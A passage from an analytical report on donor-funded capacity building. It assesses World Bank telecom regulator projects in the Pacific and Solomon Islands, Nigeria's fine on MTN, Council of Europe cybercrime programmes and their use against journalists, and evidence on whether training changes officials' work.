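McKenzie also criticised the evaluators for judging projects by whether they met their stated targets. Whether a project meets a target for phone subscriptions can depend more on a boom or a war than on how useful the project is. Managers who know this have a reason to choose targets that market growth alone would meet.

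McKenzie was less fair about monitoring. The evaluators did criticize projects for measuring their results poorly, although he thought they had not and found this surprising. They rated monitoring as good in only 44% of budget-support loans with telecom reforms, and found that 52% of such loans had no indicator for telecom results.

### Countries with and without support

The evaluators made some comparisons with countries that the Bank had not supported. Using yearly data on developing countries, they found that mobile phones spread faster where the Bank or its private-sector arm had supported the sector, after allowing for national income, political and economic risk, and the number of people who already had a mobile phone. They separately tested whether support led to more competition between mobile companies within three years, allowing for whether a country had a separate regulator and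 had sold its state phone company.

Budget-support loans were associated with more competition, but project loans and advisory work were not. If advice and training had made regulators much better at opening markets, there should have been some sign of it in the analysis. A $111,000 product might still do some good without changing a national statistic, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. One group of advisory products was associated with faster growth in phone use. These products received money from a donor fund for infrastructure advice, were monitored more closely, and cost $227,000 each on average, compared with $94,000 for the rest.

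The result for budget-support loans is also hard to interpret. A government must meet the binding conditions before the Bank approves the loan, so the loans go to governments that are already reforming. Competition would therefore follow the loans even if the money had no effect.

McKenzie pointed out that the evaluators described these calculations only in endnotes and never printed the results. Readers therefore know the direction of each effect but not its size. The evaluators' description would fit a gain of one subscription per 100 people or a gain of twenty.

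A 2001 study by the economist Scott Wallsten covered 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Wallsten compared each country with itself over time and found that competition was associated with more phone lines per person and cheaper calls. Selling the state phone company brought few benefits by itself, but the results were better where a separate regulator existed. This agrees with what Trillas and Montoya found about independent regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean.

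Wallsten and the Bank's evaluators recorded only whether a separate regulator existed, so one with 200 staff and a large legal budget counts the same as one with a single official and no office of its own. Their data therefore do not show whether more money or training would make an existing regulator more effective.

### The Pacific regional project

In July 2014 the World Bank approved a $4.5 million grant to strengthen telecom regulators in the Pacific, with the stated aim of serving consumers and businesses better (World Bank, 2014). The money went to the University of the South Pacific, which was to run a regional centre offering training, research and expert advice to eleven countries.

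The idea made sense for very small states. The World Bank's *Project Appraisal Document* (2014) explains that some Pacific markets are too small to pay for a regulator through licence fees or levies on operators. Three countries were still planning a regulator, Tuvalu had none, and in Tonga the ministry acted as regulator. The countries with established regulators wanted help with enforcement, including investigating anticompetitive conduct, using computer forensics and presenting cases in court.

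The World Bank's *Implementation Status & Results* (2014) lists the project's targets, which included 20 training programmes with at least 15 staff each, 12 regional events, five working papers and 200 visits to an advisory website. It also lists targets for market data and for two scores, from 1 to 5, rating the impact of the Bank's help. None of the targets measured regulators' decisions, so the university could have met them all even if every regulator in the Pacific had ignored every breach.

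Even these simple counts were unreliable. The first status report, in December 2014, recorded five training programmes, three events and 50 website visits, although the project had spent nothing and had not yet hired a director. The figures match one year's share of the final targets, so somebody probably entered planned figures as results. The director started in May 2015, and the World Bank's *Implementation Status & Results Report* (2015) corrected the number of training programmes to zero.

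The figure was still zero in April 2016, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Status & Results Report* (2016). The project was then 21 months old and had spent 10% of its money. It had produced three papers but held no events and recorded no website visits, and the knowledge website that had existed at the start no longer counted as working. Bank staff nevertheless rated progress "moderately satisfactory" and the overall risk low. They did say that the university needed to manage procurement and the quality of staff work more closely, and that the committee of participating countries was not very involved. They also wanted clearer rules on how a country could ask for advice.

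The project closed in July 2020, a year later than planned. The Bank rated its outcome unsatisfactory and the quality of its monitoring negligible. One lesson in the World Bank's *Pacific Islands* is that a project of this kind needs a regional institution whose mandate matches the technical work, or some other way of running the project. According to Cybil Portal's *P4*, a $0.5 million cybersecurity component that the Bank added later produced a model and templates for national cybersecurity plans, which were again documents for governments to adapt.

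The centre's first phase supports the Bank's explanation. LIRNEasia, a telecom policy research organisation, won the contract to set it up and sent one of its senior fellows to be the first director. The centre opened on the university's campus in November 2011 with World Bank money. LIRNEasia's *PIRRC Archives* describe a training course in Samoa where policymakers and regulators from 13 Pacific countries chose the subjects. The writer, who had worked with such officials since 2006, had never seen them so enthusiastic. LIRNEasia was praising its own project, but the course did take place, whereas the university's project had held no courses after 21 months.

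The university already hosted the centre in that first phase. It was chosen for its regional reach, its mandate to spread knowledge and its distance-learning network, which are good reasons for choosing somebody to teach a course but less relevant to helping a regulator decide whether a phone company has abused its position. Some regulators may still have used the project's advice well, but the project's monitoring was too poor to show whether they did.

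### Solomon Islands pays for a regulator

Until December 2009, Solomon Telekom provided all phone services in Solomon Islands, a country of about 526,000 people spread over hundreds of islands. Its network reached only about a tenth of the population. The government negotiated an end to the monopoly, passed a new telecom law and licensed a second mobile company, Bemobile. The first commissioner of the new Telecommunications Commission, recruited from abroad, took office in February 2010.

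The government had promised Solomon Telekom compensation for losing its monopoly and intended to use licence fees to pay part of it, so the commission would have no income of its own for about five years. The World Bank and Australia filled the gap with about $6 million. Most of it paid for staff, legal advice, equipment and running costs, and some paid for training. The Bank had also advised the government on telecoms since 2004.

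The regulator began with rules and technical decisions. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (2015) credits it with a system for connecting the two companies' networks, a plan for phone numbers and the allocation of radio frequencies. The regulator declined to cap prices because it expected competition to lower them, and it dropped a plan for a third mobile licence because the market was small. It issued four administrative orders, but the Bank does not say what they required.

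The clearest case of enforcement involved Bemobile, whose licence required it to extend its network on a fixed schedule. When Bemobile fell behind in 2010, the commission intervened with help from lawyers the project paid for. It also intervened over advertising and pricing, and sent staff to check whether Solomon Telekom was maintaining its subsidised rural lines. This puts Solomon Islands at step four of the ladder if the action against Bemobile included a binding order, and at step three if not. No fine from those years is known.

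By March 2015 mobile networks covered 89% of Solomon Islands' population, and there were 66 subscriptions per 100 people, up from 8. The price of a three-minute local call had fallen from $1.20 to $0.56. McKenzie's objection applies here too, but with less force than in Armenia. The global mobile boom largely missed Solomon Islands during the monopoly, while networks in Fiji and Samoa, which had already opened their markets, covered over 90% of people. Growth began when the monopoly ended, so opening the market probably explains most of it. The regulator's contribution is harder to measure. The Bank admits that it cannot easily attribute results for the whole sector to a project that mainly covered an office's running costs.

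The project offers a comparison within one government. It also paid for an adviser to help the communications ministry develop policy, but the ministry had almost no staff for the adviser to work with. The ministry advertised for a director and a deputy at least three times and still had neither when the project ended. Over the same five years, the commission, which could set its own pay, recruited and kept a small team of specialists. The ministry struggled to hire people to train, a problem that more courses would not have solved.

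Independence had drawbacks as well, because a regulator that can refuse a minister may also refuse its donor. The commission claimed that its status exempted it from the Bank's normal financial checks, and the project had to return $107,878 of ineligible spending. It also rejected advice to consult companies and experts about internet access in remote areas.

The commission has kept operating for more than eleven years since its foreign funding ended. It issued the *Telecommunications (Subscriber Registration) Directives 2023*, which include penalties. It has also licensed the satellite company Starlink, according to the Solomon Star's *Elon Musk-owned Starlink given license to provide telecommunication services in Solomon Islands*.

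The Telecommunications Commission Solomon Islands has moved more slowly with the state-owned submarine cable company. In January 2020 it gave the company an interim licence, which its *TCSI issues interim licence to SISCC* describes as a step towards a full one. The two sides had not agreed permanent terms, including wholesale prices, by June 2021. The commission extended the licence for a year and then issued a second interim one, as its *Interim Telecommunications Licence* explains. Keeping the cable working was probably the right choice for the public, but it does not amount to the repeated sanctions against a powerful firm or state body that step six requires.

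### Licences, levies and rivals

One advantage a telecom regulator has over a data protection authority is the licence. A phone company cannot operate legally without one, and a small internet provider goes out of business if it loses its licence. A phone company's masts and cables also stay in the country if it leaves.

The threat of closure is weaker against a large operator. Bemobile had 41% of the Solomon Islands market four years after its launch, and closing it would have cut off its customers and restored the monopoly. Its managers would have known that the commission did not want this. Laffont's example of the Tanzanian mobile operator shows how such a threat can fail. Regulators therefore need smaller penalties they can realistically use.

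Another advantage is income from licence fees. Solomon Islands law limits these fees to 2% of the industry's revenue, and at the end of the project the commission calculated that they would cover its costs. It can also issue its own fee rules, as it did in the *Telecommunications (Supplementary Licence Fee) Regulations 2017* (2017). It collects from a handful of companies that it already supervises, whereas Kenya's data protection authority must register thousands of organisations and still gets only a small part of its budget from registration.

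A levy can fund a regulator only if the market is large enough. The Bank's project allotted about $5 million over five years to the Solomon Islands regulator, or $1 million a year. A 2% levy would raise that much only if the industry had revenue of $50 million, about $95 per inhabitant. Tuvalu has around 11,000 people. If its phone companies also earned $95 per person, the levy would raise about $21,000 a year, less than the cost of one experienced lawyer. The smallest states would have to share a regulator or rely on permanent subsidy, so the idea behind the Pacific project was reasonable even though the project failed.

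Levies on industry revenue can also bias a regulator. If the regulator forces prices down by 10% and people make no more calls than before, industry revenue and the regulator's income both fall by 10%. That gives the regulator a small financial reason to tolerate high prices, although levy funding also frees it from a finance minister who could cut its budget.

Telecom regulators also benefit from companies wanting rules enforced against one another. A new operator cannot attract customers if the old one refuses to connect its calls, so it has a strong reason to complain, and it has the engineers and lawyers to document the offence. Solomon Telekom and Bemobile signed a connection agreement in April 2010, two months after the commissioner started work. A data protection authority rarely has such help, since a company gains little from reporting how a rival handles customer records.

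Rivalry between operators protects customers less when all the operators benefit from the same practice. When mobile data became more expensive in Solomon Islands, complaints came from the public and the leader of the opposition, Matthew Wale, who blamed changes by Solomon Telekom, now called Our Telekom. Nafu reports in *TCSI addresses public concern over data service changes* that the commission responded after talks with the operators and others. In such cases the regulator has to find its own evidence, as data protection authorities usually do.

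### Nigeria's fine on MTN

In October 2015, the Nigerian Communications Commission fined the phone company MTN 1.04 trillion naira, about $5.2 billion, for failing to disconnect roughly 5.2 million SIM cards without proper registration by the regulator's deadline. The penalty was 200,000 naira per card. The government wanted every SIM registered partly because the armed group Boko Haram used mobile phones.

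MTN stayed in Nigeria and paid a reduced fine. The regulator cut the fine to 780 billion naira in December 2015, and MTN went to court. It withdrew the case two months later and made a first payment of 50 billion naira. In June 2016 MTN announced a settlement with the federal government for 330 billion naira, about $1.7 billion at the official exchange rate, to be paid over three years. It made the last payment in 2019.

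Even at 32% of the original fine, the final sum made ignoring the deadline very expensive for MTN. It was nearly eight times the penalty that Nigeria's competition regulator later imposed on Meta, and it came to about 63,000 naira ($320) for each SIM card. The World Bank's evaluators estimated that a typical mobile customer in a developing country brought in about $5 a month in 2010. At that rate, MTN would have needed more than five years of revenue from each unregistered customer to cover the reduced fine.

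The regulator had already fined the country's four main mobile operators a total of 1.17 billion naira in 2012 for poor service. Nigeria's telecom regulator has a good claim to step six because it has sanctioned the biggest companies before and collected a large fine in full on its settled terms. The country's data protection regulator, which faces some equally powerful companies, remains at step four.

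The MTN case shows what a telecom regulator can do to a company with a licence and a network to lose, but it is weaker evidence about regulators that act without government support. SIM card registration helped the security services as well as the regulator, and made it easier for the state to identify who was calling whom. The government negotiated the final amount of the fine and received the money. It would have benefited much less from a fine for overcharging customers, and ministers might have been more willing to drop it.

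## Cybercrime and cybersecurity programmes, and how the laws were used

The Nigerian government wanted every SIM card registered for its own security reasons. Many governments have similar reasons to want police who can trace people online, so cybercrime programmes may find willing partners more easily than data protection programmes. The Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest, which runs the best-documented programme, has helped dozens of states change their laws, but far less is known about how police and courts used those laws.

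### Fifty-eight results for €50.6 million

The Council of Europe (2023) published an independent evaluation of its work on cybercrime and human trafficking from 2018 to 2021. The consultants interviewed 135 people, received 292 survey responses and read more than 300 documents. Nine cybercrime projects were active in those years, with combined budgets of €50.6 million. The evaluators traced 58 results to these projects: 30 in legislation, four in policy, three in working practices, 13 in stronger institutions and eight in cooperation between agencies.

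The evaluators separated results that prepared a state to act from those in which it had changed a law, policy or practice. The second group had 28 results, of which 23 were in legislation and only one was in working practices. The evaluators' summary also reports one change in practice, probably because it counts only this group. Six of the nine projects were still running, so the final numbers may be higher. But unless the projects add dozens more changes in practice, the programme will still have produced mostly laws.

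That was largely what the Council had asked for. Four of the office's nine official indicators for 2018 and 2019 counted activities, such as training events, and the indicator for improved legislation had no target. None counted investigations or convictions. The evaluators criticised this way of setting targets, but still concluded that there was "unequivocal evidence" of great success. Some of their evidence was weak, such as the 22.8 million Bing search results they cited to show the cybercrime treaty's wider influence.

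### Training compared with outside monitoring

The Council's anti-trafficking treaty has strong outside monitoring, meaning periodic published reviews of each country's practice. A group of 15 independent experts called GRETA sends each member state a questionnaire, visits the country and publishes a report. A committee of member states then adopts recommendations, and governments report back on what they have done. The Council's cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, largely lacks such monitoring.

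Under the Budapest Convention, a committee of member states reviews how countries apply particular articles. In 2017 it published a review on penalties, its last before the evaluation, and then paused reviews for about four years to negotiate a new protocol. Cybercrime projects therefore ran from 2018 to 2021 without any new reviews.

The table compares the results the evaluators counted. The monitoring column starts in late 2016 because the evaluators wanted to allow for recent changes that governments had not yet reported.

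| Result | Nine cybercrime projects (€50.6 million) | Ten anti-trafficking projects (€5.6 million) | Anti-trafficking monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 30 | 4 | 46 |
| Policy | 4 | 5 | 38 |
| Working practices | 3 | 13 | 76 |
| Stronger institutions | 13 | 3 | Not counted |
| Cooperation | 8 | 11 | Not counted |
| Total | 58 | 36 | 160 |

Monitoring and training both seem to have changed what officials do in anti-trafficking work. In the table, 48% of the changes in legislation, policy and practice that followed monitoring were in practice. The figure was 59% for the anti-trafficking projects and 8% for the cybercrime projects. The large gap is therefore between the two subjects rather than between monitoring and training.

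This may be partly because anti-trafficking projects often dealt with procedures that a single ministry or agency could adopt, such as a guide to identifying victims and referring them to help. The cybercrime projects put more effort into getting states to join the treaty, which requires them to change their laws first.

The countries were also very different. Forty-six of the 48 states in the anti-trafficking treaty belong to the Council of Europe, and many are in the EU or hope to join it. The evaluators found that EU membership, or the prospect of it, was itself an important cause of new anti-trafficking laws. By contrast, about 45% of the cybercrime money went to global projects.

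The figures also came from different sources. Those for changes after monitoring came largely from governments' replies to recommendations, where governments have good reason to mention every new guideline. The evaluators did not check whether the measures solved the problems that GRETA had raised. The figures for projects came from project documents, and half of the anti-trafficking projects had not finished.

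Among the places that GRETA monitored, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Serbia and Türkiye also had an anti-trafficking project in these years. They reported an average of five changes, compared with four in the 34 monitored countries without a project of their own. North Macedonia, with eight, accounts for most of the difference. Projects may have added a little to the effect of monitoring, but even that is uncertain because countries did not receive projects at random.

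GRETA monitored every treaty member, so there is also no comparison group to show how many of the 160 changes would have happened anyway. Still, monitoring was followed by changes in working practice in dozens of countries, which makes it a promising addition to programmes that now offer only drafting and training. The evidence would be more convincing if someone other than the governments had verified the changes.

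### What comes before a new cybercrime law

The evaluators also asked why some states change their cybercrime laws. They studied 41 countries, including Nigeria, France and Tonga, using qualitative comparative analysis. When there are too few cases for ordinary statistics, this method can be used to find which combinations of conditions come before an outcome.

For each country, the researchers recorded whether it had changed its law and whether each of ten conditions had been present in the three years before. The conditions included a Council project, a Council assessment, media coverage, pressure from civil society, pressure from companies and the inclusion of cybercrime in national policy. They then looked for combinations of conditions associated with a new law.

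Suppose two countries each had a project and media coverage and changed their laws, but only one had a national policy. The analyst can then drop national policy from the explanation, because the law changed with or without it. If a third country had only a project and kept its old law, a project alone is not sufficient. If a fourth changed its law without a project, a project is not necessary.

The evaluators concluded that the Council's assessments and projects were very relevant but not sufficient, and that they worked best alongside media coverage and a place in national policy. Some countries changed their laws without either an assessment or a project, usually when those two conditions were combined with pressure from civil society, companies and other international organisations. Among the Council's own staff who were surveyed, however, about 79% rated its projects as entirely relevant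 to legal change, while only about 11% said the same of media coverage.

These conclusions rest on little variation, because all but four of the 41 countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany and Panama) had changed their law. With so few exceptions, one wrong survey answer could alter the result. Germany had joined the Budapest Convention years earlier, so it may have had nothing left to change. The ten conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, and 41 countries can cover at most 4% of them.

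A simpler comparison using the same answers gives a similar result. The Council named 21 countries as beneficiaries of its regional or global projects, and 20 of them (95%) changed their law, compared with 17 of the other 20 countries (85%). Two more changes in the second group would have nearly closed the gap.

The evaluators recommended that the Council work more closely with the media and other allies. That is sensible advice for getting laws passed, but their method did not measure enforcement. They did not judge the quality of the new laws, and a country that passed one counted as a success even if its police never opened a case. They also found that the cybercrime assessments had little effect on legal change, and suggested rethinking them. This is consistent with the more hopeful results from anti-trafficking work, because a review of how countries apply one article on penalties is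 much less demanding for a government than a visit and a list of recommendations.

### The office's own figures

The office reports that it has supported about 2,700 activities for some 140 countries since 2014. In 2025 it supported 294, and around 50 priority countries could receive the full range of help. The seven projects' totals for that year add up to 401, probably because projects that shared an event each counted it.

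Its main measure of success is the rise from 70 to 134 in the number of states with cybercrime offences in line with the treaty. African states account for 28 of the 64 added, having gone from six to 34. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) describes these states as having offences "largely in place", meaning their laws correspond to most of the relevant articles but may not match them fully. It describes itself as a cursory overview.

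They also believe that reform has sped up significantly since 2018. Their figures show a smaller change, from 4.6 additional states a year between 2013 and 2018 to about 5.2 a year since. The increase was clearer in Africa, where the rate rose from 1.6 states a year to about 2.5.

By the end of 2025, 104 states largely had the legal powers needed to investigate these crimes, such as ordering a company to preserve data or searching a computer for evidence. That was 30 fewer than had the offences in place. Many of the others rely on general search and seizure rules, which may work for a phone in a suspect's pocket but less well for messages on a company's server. The Council's staff also found that draft laws often wait for years or disappear, and that some governments adopt a law without the regulations needed to apply it.

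States that had help with legislation can be roughly compared with states that did not. A Council of Europe impact sheet for its main global projects, covering March 2016 to December 2024, lists 44 countries that received support on legislation and 29 with legislation largely in place. If the 29 are among the 44, 66% of the supported countries had such legislation. A year later, 58% of the other 101 states outside Europe had it.

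This eight-point difference may understate the effect of the help, since the office tends to work with countries that need a new law, or overstate it, since those countries had usually asked for help. Most states without this support also passed similar laws, and the treaty itself may have influenced them. The Council estimates that 85% of the world's states have used the treaty as a guide or source.

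### Arrests, but few counts of convictions

The office's report for 2025 gives no number of prosecutions or convictions in any country it helped, so it does not show how many of those countries have reached step four of the enforcement ladder. The EU Global Threats programme's *GLACY-e*, a page on the office's current global project, lists treaty accessions, people trained and an INTERPOL operation with 32 arrests and 41 seized servers. The office also supported an operation in Asia in which investigators identified 136 children as victims of abuse and 70 suspects. That operation was valuable, particularly for the children, but these figures do not show how many suspects were later convicted.

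The programme's first global project ran from 2013 to 2016 with a budget of €3.35 million. According to the Cybil Portal's *GLACY (Global Action Cybercrime)*, one of its seven intended results was that governments would be able to assess their own progress in investigating, prosecuting and judging cybercrime. In July 2016 the project held a workshop in Morocco on using statistics to measure the efficiency of cybercrime laws. However, the outcomes listed for the project are four countries joining the treaty and a new computer emergency team in Tonga.

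The successor project, GLACY+, began in October 2016. The Cybil Portal records a budget of €18.9 million and 17 priority countries, including Nigeria. Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission reported 4,111 convictions in 2024, many for internet fraud. That total is not a count of convictions under the Cybercrimes Act, because it includes other financial crimes and prosecutors can also use older fraud laws.

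These convictions are also poor evidence that the programme worked. The commission dates from 2003, more than a decade before GLACY+, and had been prosecuting email fraudsters for years. The Cybil Portal's *Third African Forum on Cybercrime (2025)* lists separate British-funded forensic and judicial training to improve the prosecution of cybercrime in Nigeria. To isolate the effect of any of this training, one would need yearly counts of cases that police opened, cases that reached court and cases that failed because of bad evidence. If the training worked, fewer cases should fail because of bad evidence soon after the courses, even if the number of arrests stayed the same.

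### Nigerian reporters and the Cybercrimes Act

Nigeria's parliament passed the Cybercrimes Act in 2015. Most of it deals with offences such as hacking and fraud, but section 24, on cyberstalking, originally made it a crime to send a message that was "grossly offensive", or one the sender knew was false and sent to cause "annoyance", "insult" or "needless anxiety". The penalty was up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 7 million naira, or both. Almost any report that embarrassed an official could lead to a complaint under this section, even if the charge later failed.

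In August 2019 police arrested Agba Jalingo, publisher of the news site CrossRiverWatch, after the site alleged that the governor of Cross River State had diverted 500 million naira. Prosecutors charged Jalingo with treason, terrorism and cybercrime. Jalingo spent almost six months in custody before getting bail and was acquitted in 2022. Whatever the prosecutors intended, that detention was a heavy punishment for a story, and a list of convictions would not include it.

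The court of the Economic Community of West African States ruled in 2020 that section 24 violated freedom of expression, and ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend it. Parliament narrowed it in February 2024. The offence now covers pornographic messages, and messages the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life.

Just over two months later, police detained Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter at the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, over an alleged violation of the Act. Ojukwu had written about a payment of 147 million naira from a presidential aide's office to a restaurant, supposedly for a building project. Police held him for about ten days and moved him from Lagos to their national cybercrime centre in Abuja. The amendment had not stopped officers from using the Act to detain a journalist, which suggests that changing the text is only part of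 the remedy.

The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, had by then counted at least 25 journalists prosecuted under the Act since 2015. That is about three a year, against thousands of convictions for fraud and other financial crimes. Critics of cybercrime laws would expect such a small share, and it means a programme could truthfully report a large rise in cybercrime convictions without anyone noticing the cases against journalists.

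### Online libel in the Philippines

The Philippines was a priority country in both global projects. Its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 made online libel a crime, with a heavier penalty than libel in print. In 2017 a businessman, Wilfredo Keng, complained about an article that the news site Rappler had published in May 2012, several months before the Act became law. Prosecutors argued that Rappler had republished it in February 2014 by correcting a spelling mistake. In June 2020 a Manila court convicted Rappler's head, Maria Ressa, and a former researcher, Reynaldo Santos, and sentenced them to up to six years in prison. They remained free on bail. The Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in 2022, and Ressa and Santos appealed to the Supreme Court.

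On the enforcement ladder, this conviction counts the same as one for stealing from a bank account.

The case also comes closer than the Nigerian ones to involving people the programme had trained. In June 2016 the Council's project helped run five courses for 165 Philippine judges, prosecutors and investigators, including staff of the National Bureau of Investigation's cybercrime division. That division later received Keng's complaint. The bureau first said too much time had passed to bring a case, but then recommended charges.

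There is no evidence that the officers on the case had taken a training course, and they would have had little need for one, since the article was on a public website. The case turned on legal and political decisions about whether the Act could cover an old article and whether to pursue it. Forensic training would matter much more if police had to extract a reporter's messages to find a source.

The treaty also did not require the law used in the case. The Budapest Convention covers illegal access, computer fraud and child abuse material, among other things, but not libel, insult or annoyance. An optional protocol does restrict speech, but only racist and xenophobic material. Philippine and Nigerian legislators added their speech offences themselves, and both laws were in force before GLACY+ began.

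Countries without priority help have done the same. Uganda has not joined the treaty and was not a priority country of GLACY+. In 2017, its authorities used the Computer Misuse Act to investigate and detain the academic Stella Nyanzi for social media posts about the country's leaders. A United Nations working group found that this was neither necessary nor proportionate. A government can also punish its critics without a cybercrime law. In Burkina Faso, a court convicted the journalist Lohé Issa Konaté of defamation for newspaper articles that accused a state prosecutor of corruption, and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights later ordered the country to change its law.

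These cases show that the persecution of journalists continued in countries that received extensive help, and that the providers had some influence they could have used. The cases do not show that capacity building causes the persecution.

### The office's reply on safeguards

The Council of Europe's discussion paper *Freedom of expression within the context of action on cybercrime* (2023) acknowledges that a number of countries have put offences such as "causing annoyance" and "spreading of rumours" into their cybercrime laws, and that some of these look vague and too broad. Its advice for legislators, police and courts relies on the test in international human rights law that any limit on speech must have a clear basis in law, be necessary and be proportionate.

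The paper also cites a 2011 report by the UN's expert on freedom of expression, who named four kinds of speech that states may treat as crimes: child abuse material, incitement to genocide, advocacy of hatred that incites violence or discrimination, and incitement to terrorism. The expert also said that states should never restrict reporting on government corruption. The Jalingo and Ojukwu stories both reported alleged corruption, so by this standard neither should have led to an arrest.

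Advice on legal reform has limited force if states can join the treaty without following it. The Philippines joined in March 2018 with its online libel offence intact. Nigeria joined in 2022, two years after the regional court's ruling and before parliament had changed section 24. Membership makes a state eligible for the office's wider help with training and investigation, so the Council had something to offer in return for reform when it admitted them.

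The argument for admitting such states anyway is that staying in contact may achieve more than excluding them. The office supported further reform of Nigeria's cybercrime law in 2025, which it could hardly have done if Nigeria had been excluded. But the argument is convincing only if the office publishes what the reforms change, including whether arrests of journalists fall.

The 2023 evaluators found no negative unintended effects, even though the Manila court convicted Ressa during the period they covered. They had asked about such effects in surveys and interviews, and their instructions allowed them to rely on anecdotes. Many respondents found the question hard to answer. The evaluators visited Austria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco and Romania, but not Nigeria or the Philippines. They could reasonably say that the programme did not cause a prosecution under a 2012 law, but finding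 no harm in such a limited search is weak evidence that there was none.

The evaluators did record a complaint from digital rights groups, which felt ignored while the Council negotiated its newest protocol, on sharing electronic evidence across borders. The evaluators recommended a regular forum with civil society. It would be more effective to extend GRETA's method to cybercrime, with independent experts who visit each country, meet defence lawyers and reporters, and publish their findings. Each report could include the number of people charged with speech offences, which no government currently has to send to the Council.

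### Incident response teams and maturity reviews

Cybersecurity programmes also pay for work that has little to do with courts. An incident response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, takes reports of attacks on computer systems, warns organisations about weaknesses and helps them recover. It usually cannot punish anyone, so the enforcement ladder is a poor measure of its work. Success would mean that attacks do less damage or that organisations repair weaknesses sooner.

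Tonga's experience shows how a programme can help start such a team. Its officials visited Sri Lanka's team in February 2016 and Mauritius's in March, and Tonga launched its own in July. The launch does not show whether the team has since prevented or shortened any attacks, and the project ended three months later.

Britain's reviews of its own programmes are more candid than most. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)* covers a global cyber programme with £20.45 million for the three years to March 2025. The reviewers raised its score for outputs, such as training and new tools, from 3 to 4, but its rating for outcomes stayed at "Amber" for the second year, partly because some of the work had still not been measured. The *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* reports that the UK's Africa programme, which included incident response training and exercises in Kenya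 and Nigeria, achieved almost all its outputs.

The global programme also paid £1.065 million for work by Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines and reports them to response teams. The reviewers credited Shadowserver with shortening the time that a weakness in one type of network device stayed open to attack. They also wanted an outside expert to check what the money had bought and how it led to any improvement.

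This kind of work is easier to evaluate than most capacity building because scans for vulnerable machines do not depend on what governments choose to report. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 vulnerable machines in each of two similar countries, but only one country has a trained team that receives the warnings. If 300 machines are still vulnerable there a month later, compared with 700 in the other country, the team and its warnings probably account for up to 400 repairs. Evaluators could make this comparison in dozens of countries at little cost, and the results would be much better evidence than a completed course.

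The same programme funds Oxford University's maturity reviews, which rate a country's cybersecurity in five areas, including its laws, its policies and the skills of its people. Researchers place each area at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic", based largely on group discussions with officials, companies and others in the country. The programme paid for a new review of Brazil in 2023/24.

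A review of this kind can help funders decide what to support, and the British reviewers thought it helped projects achieve more when further support followed. It is less reliable as a measure of success. The officials who describe their country's systems may want a good rating, or a poor one that attracts money, and it is easier to confirm that a strategy or a response team exists than to find out how well either works under attack.

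Two reviews of the same country, several years apart, would be more informative than one, especially alongside scans or records of real incidents. The British reviewers similarly recommended that the whole programme favour projects with a measurable return beyond the short term, and assess the people or agencies being helped at the start and the end.

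## Whether training changes what officials do

The British reviewers wanted programmes to assess people at the start and end of the help. For a training course, that would show what officials learned, but not whether they later did their jobs differently. Specialists judge training at four levels, and the World Bank planned its largest study of training around those levels.

| Level | Question | Example from a course for data protection investigators |
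|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Did participants like the course? | They give the lecturers 4.5 out of 5 |
| 2. Learning | Did they learn anything? | Their scores on a test about evidence rise from 40% to 70% |
| 3. Behaviour | Do they work differently? | A year later, their case files contain what a court needs |
| 4. Results | Did the change make a difference? | Courts overturn fewer of the authority's orders |

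Enforcement belongs to level four, but most programmes measure only level one or count attendees, because the higher levels are harder to trace. Participants' satisfaction with a course is also a poor guide to the higher levels, since most research finds little or no correlation between satisfaction and learning.

### Half of the World Bank's training changed how people worked

In the years before its 2008 evaluation, the World Bank financed about $720 million of training a year for officials, teachers, farmers and others in the countries it lends to. More than 90% of the money went through its projects, and the rest through its training arm, the World Bank Institute. The evaluation, *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development*, surveyed 548 former participants in six countries. It also studied 37 training programmes in four of those countries and included interviews there with trainees,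 their supervisors and policymakers.

Most participants learned something, but fewer changed how they worked. In 45 of the institute's courses, average test scores rose from 42.6% to 53%, although 22% of the courses produced no statistically significant gain. Sixty percent of participants in project courses and 50% of participants in the institute's courses reported substantial improvements in their main duties.

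The field studies had similar results. The evaluators could judge the effect on an institution's capacity in only 21 of the 37 programmes, and they rated it good in 11 of those. One success was in Mexico, where training in banking helped 125 savings and credit institutions qualify, or nearly qualify, for legal accreditation.

The Bank's managers objected that only 23% of the people approached had answered the survey, and only 11% in Mexico. About 55% of all respondents reported a substantial change, but participants who had used their training were probably more willing to reply. If 30% of non-respondents had seen such a change, the overall share would be about 36%. The managers also argued that some courses aim only to inform officials about policy options and so should not be expected to change their work immediately. That defence is fair for awareness seminars, but not for courses meant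 to produce investigators.

### What separated success from failure

Among respondents who reported less than a substantial change, about half said that what they had learned was not very relevant to important parts of their job. Only 8% said they had gained no significant new knowledge. Others knew how to apply the lessons but lacked the resources or support (13% for project courses and 17% for the institute's).

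These answers make it harder to attribute the failures to either a lack of skill or a lack of incentive, because the most common fault was teaching people something they did not need. Incentives may still explain some of the poor choices of participants. Some organisations used courses with travel money or daily allowances to reward favoured staff, and others sent whoever was easiest to spare. One trainee in Bangladesh estimated that only 30% of participants in a course needed it for their work, while 40% were there to "fill seats".

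Of the answers the evaluators analysed, those about support from managers and colleagues best predicted a change at work. That result is weaker than it looks, since a contented employee may praise both the course and the boss. The field studies offer better evidence. In Burkina Faso, a project taught personnel managers to evaluate staff by performance long before the government had decided to adopt the practice, so the managers could not use the skill.

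Two programmes within one Bangladeshi trade project had opposite results. A consulting firm taught the Tariff Commission to analyse trade policy, mostly through theory. The commission's leaders changed often and were not committed to reform, and its staff did not know how long they would stay. The evaluators rated the training's effect on the staff's work as poor. Training in customs software from UNCTAD worked well at the National Board of Revenue, where UNCTAD consultants stayed for two years to help staff use it. The results differed partly because software is easier to teach than policy analysis, as Pritchett and colleagues would predict.

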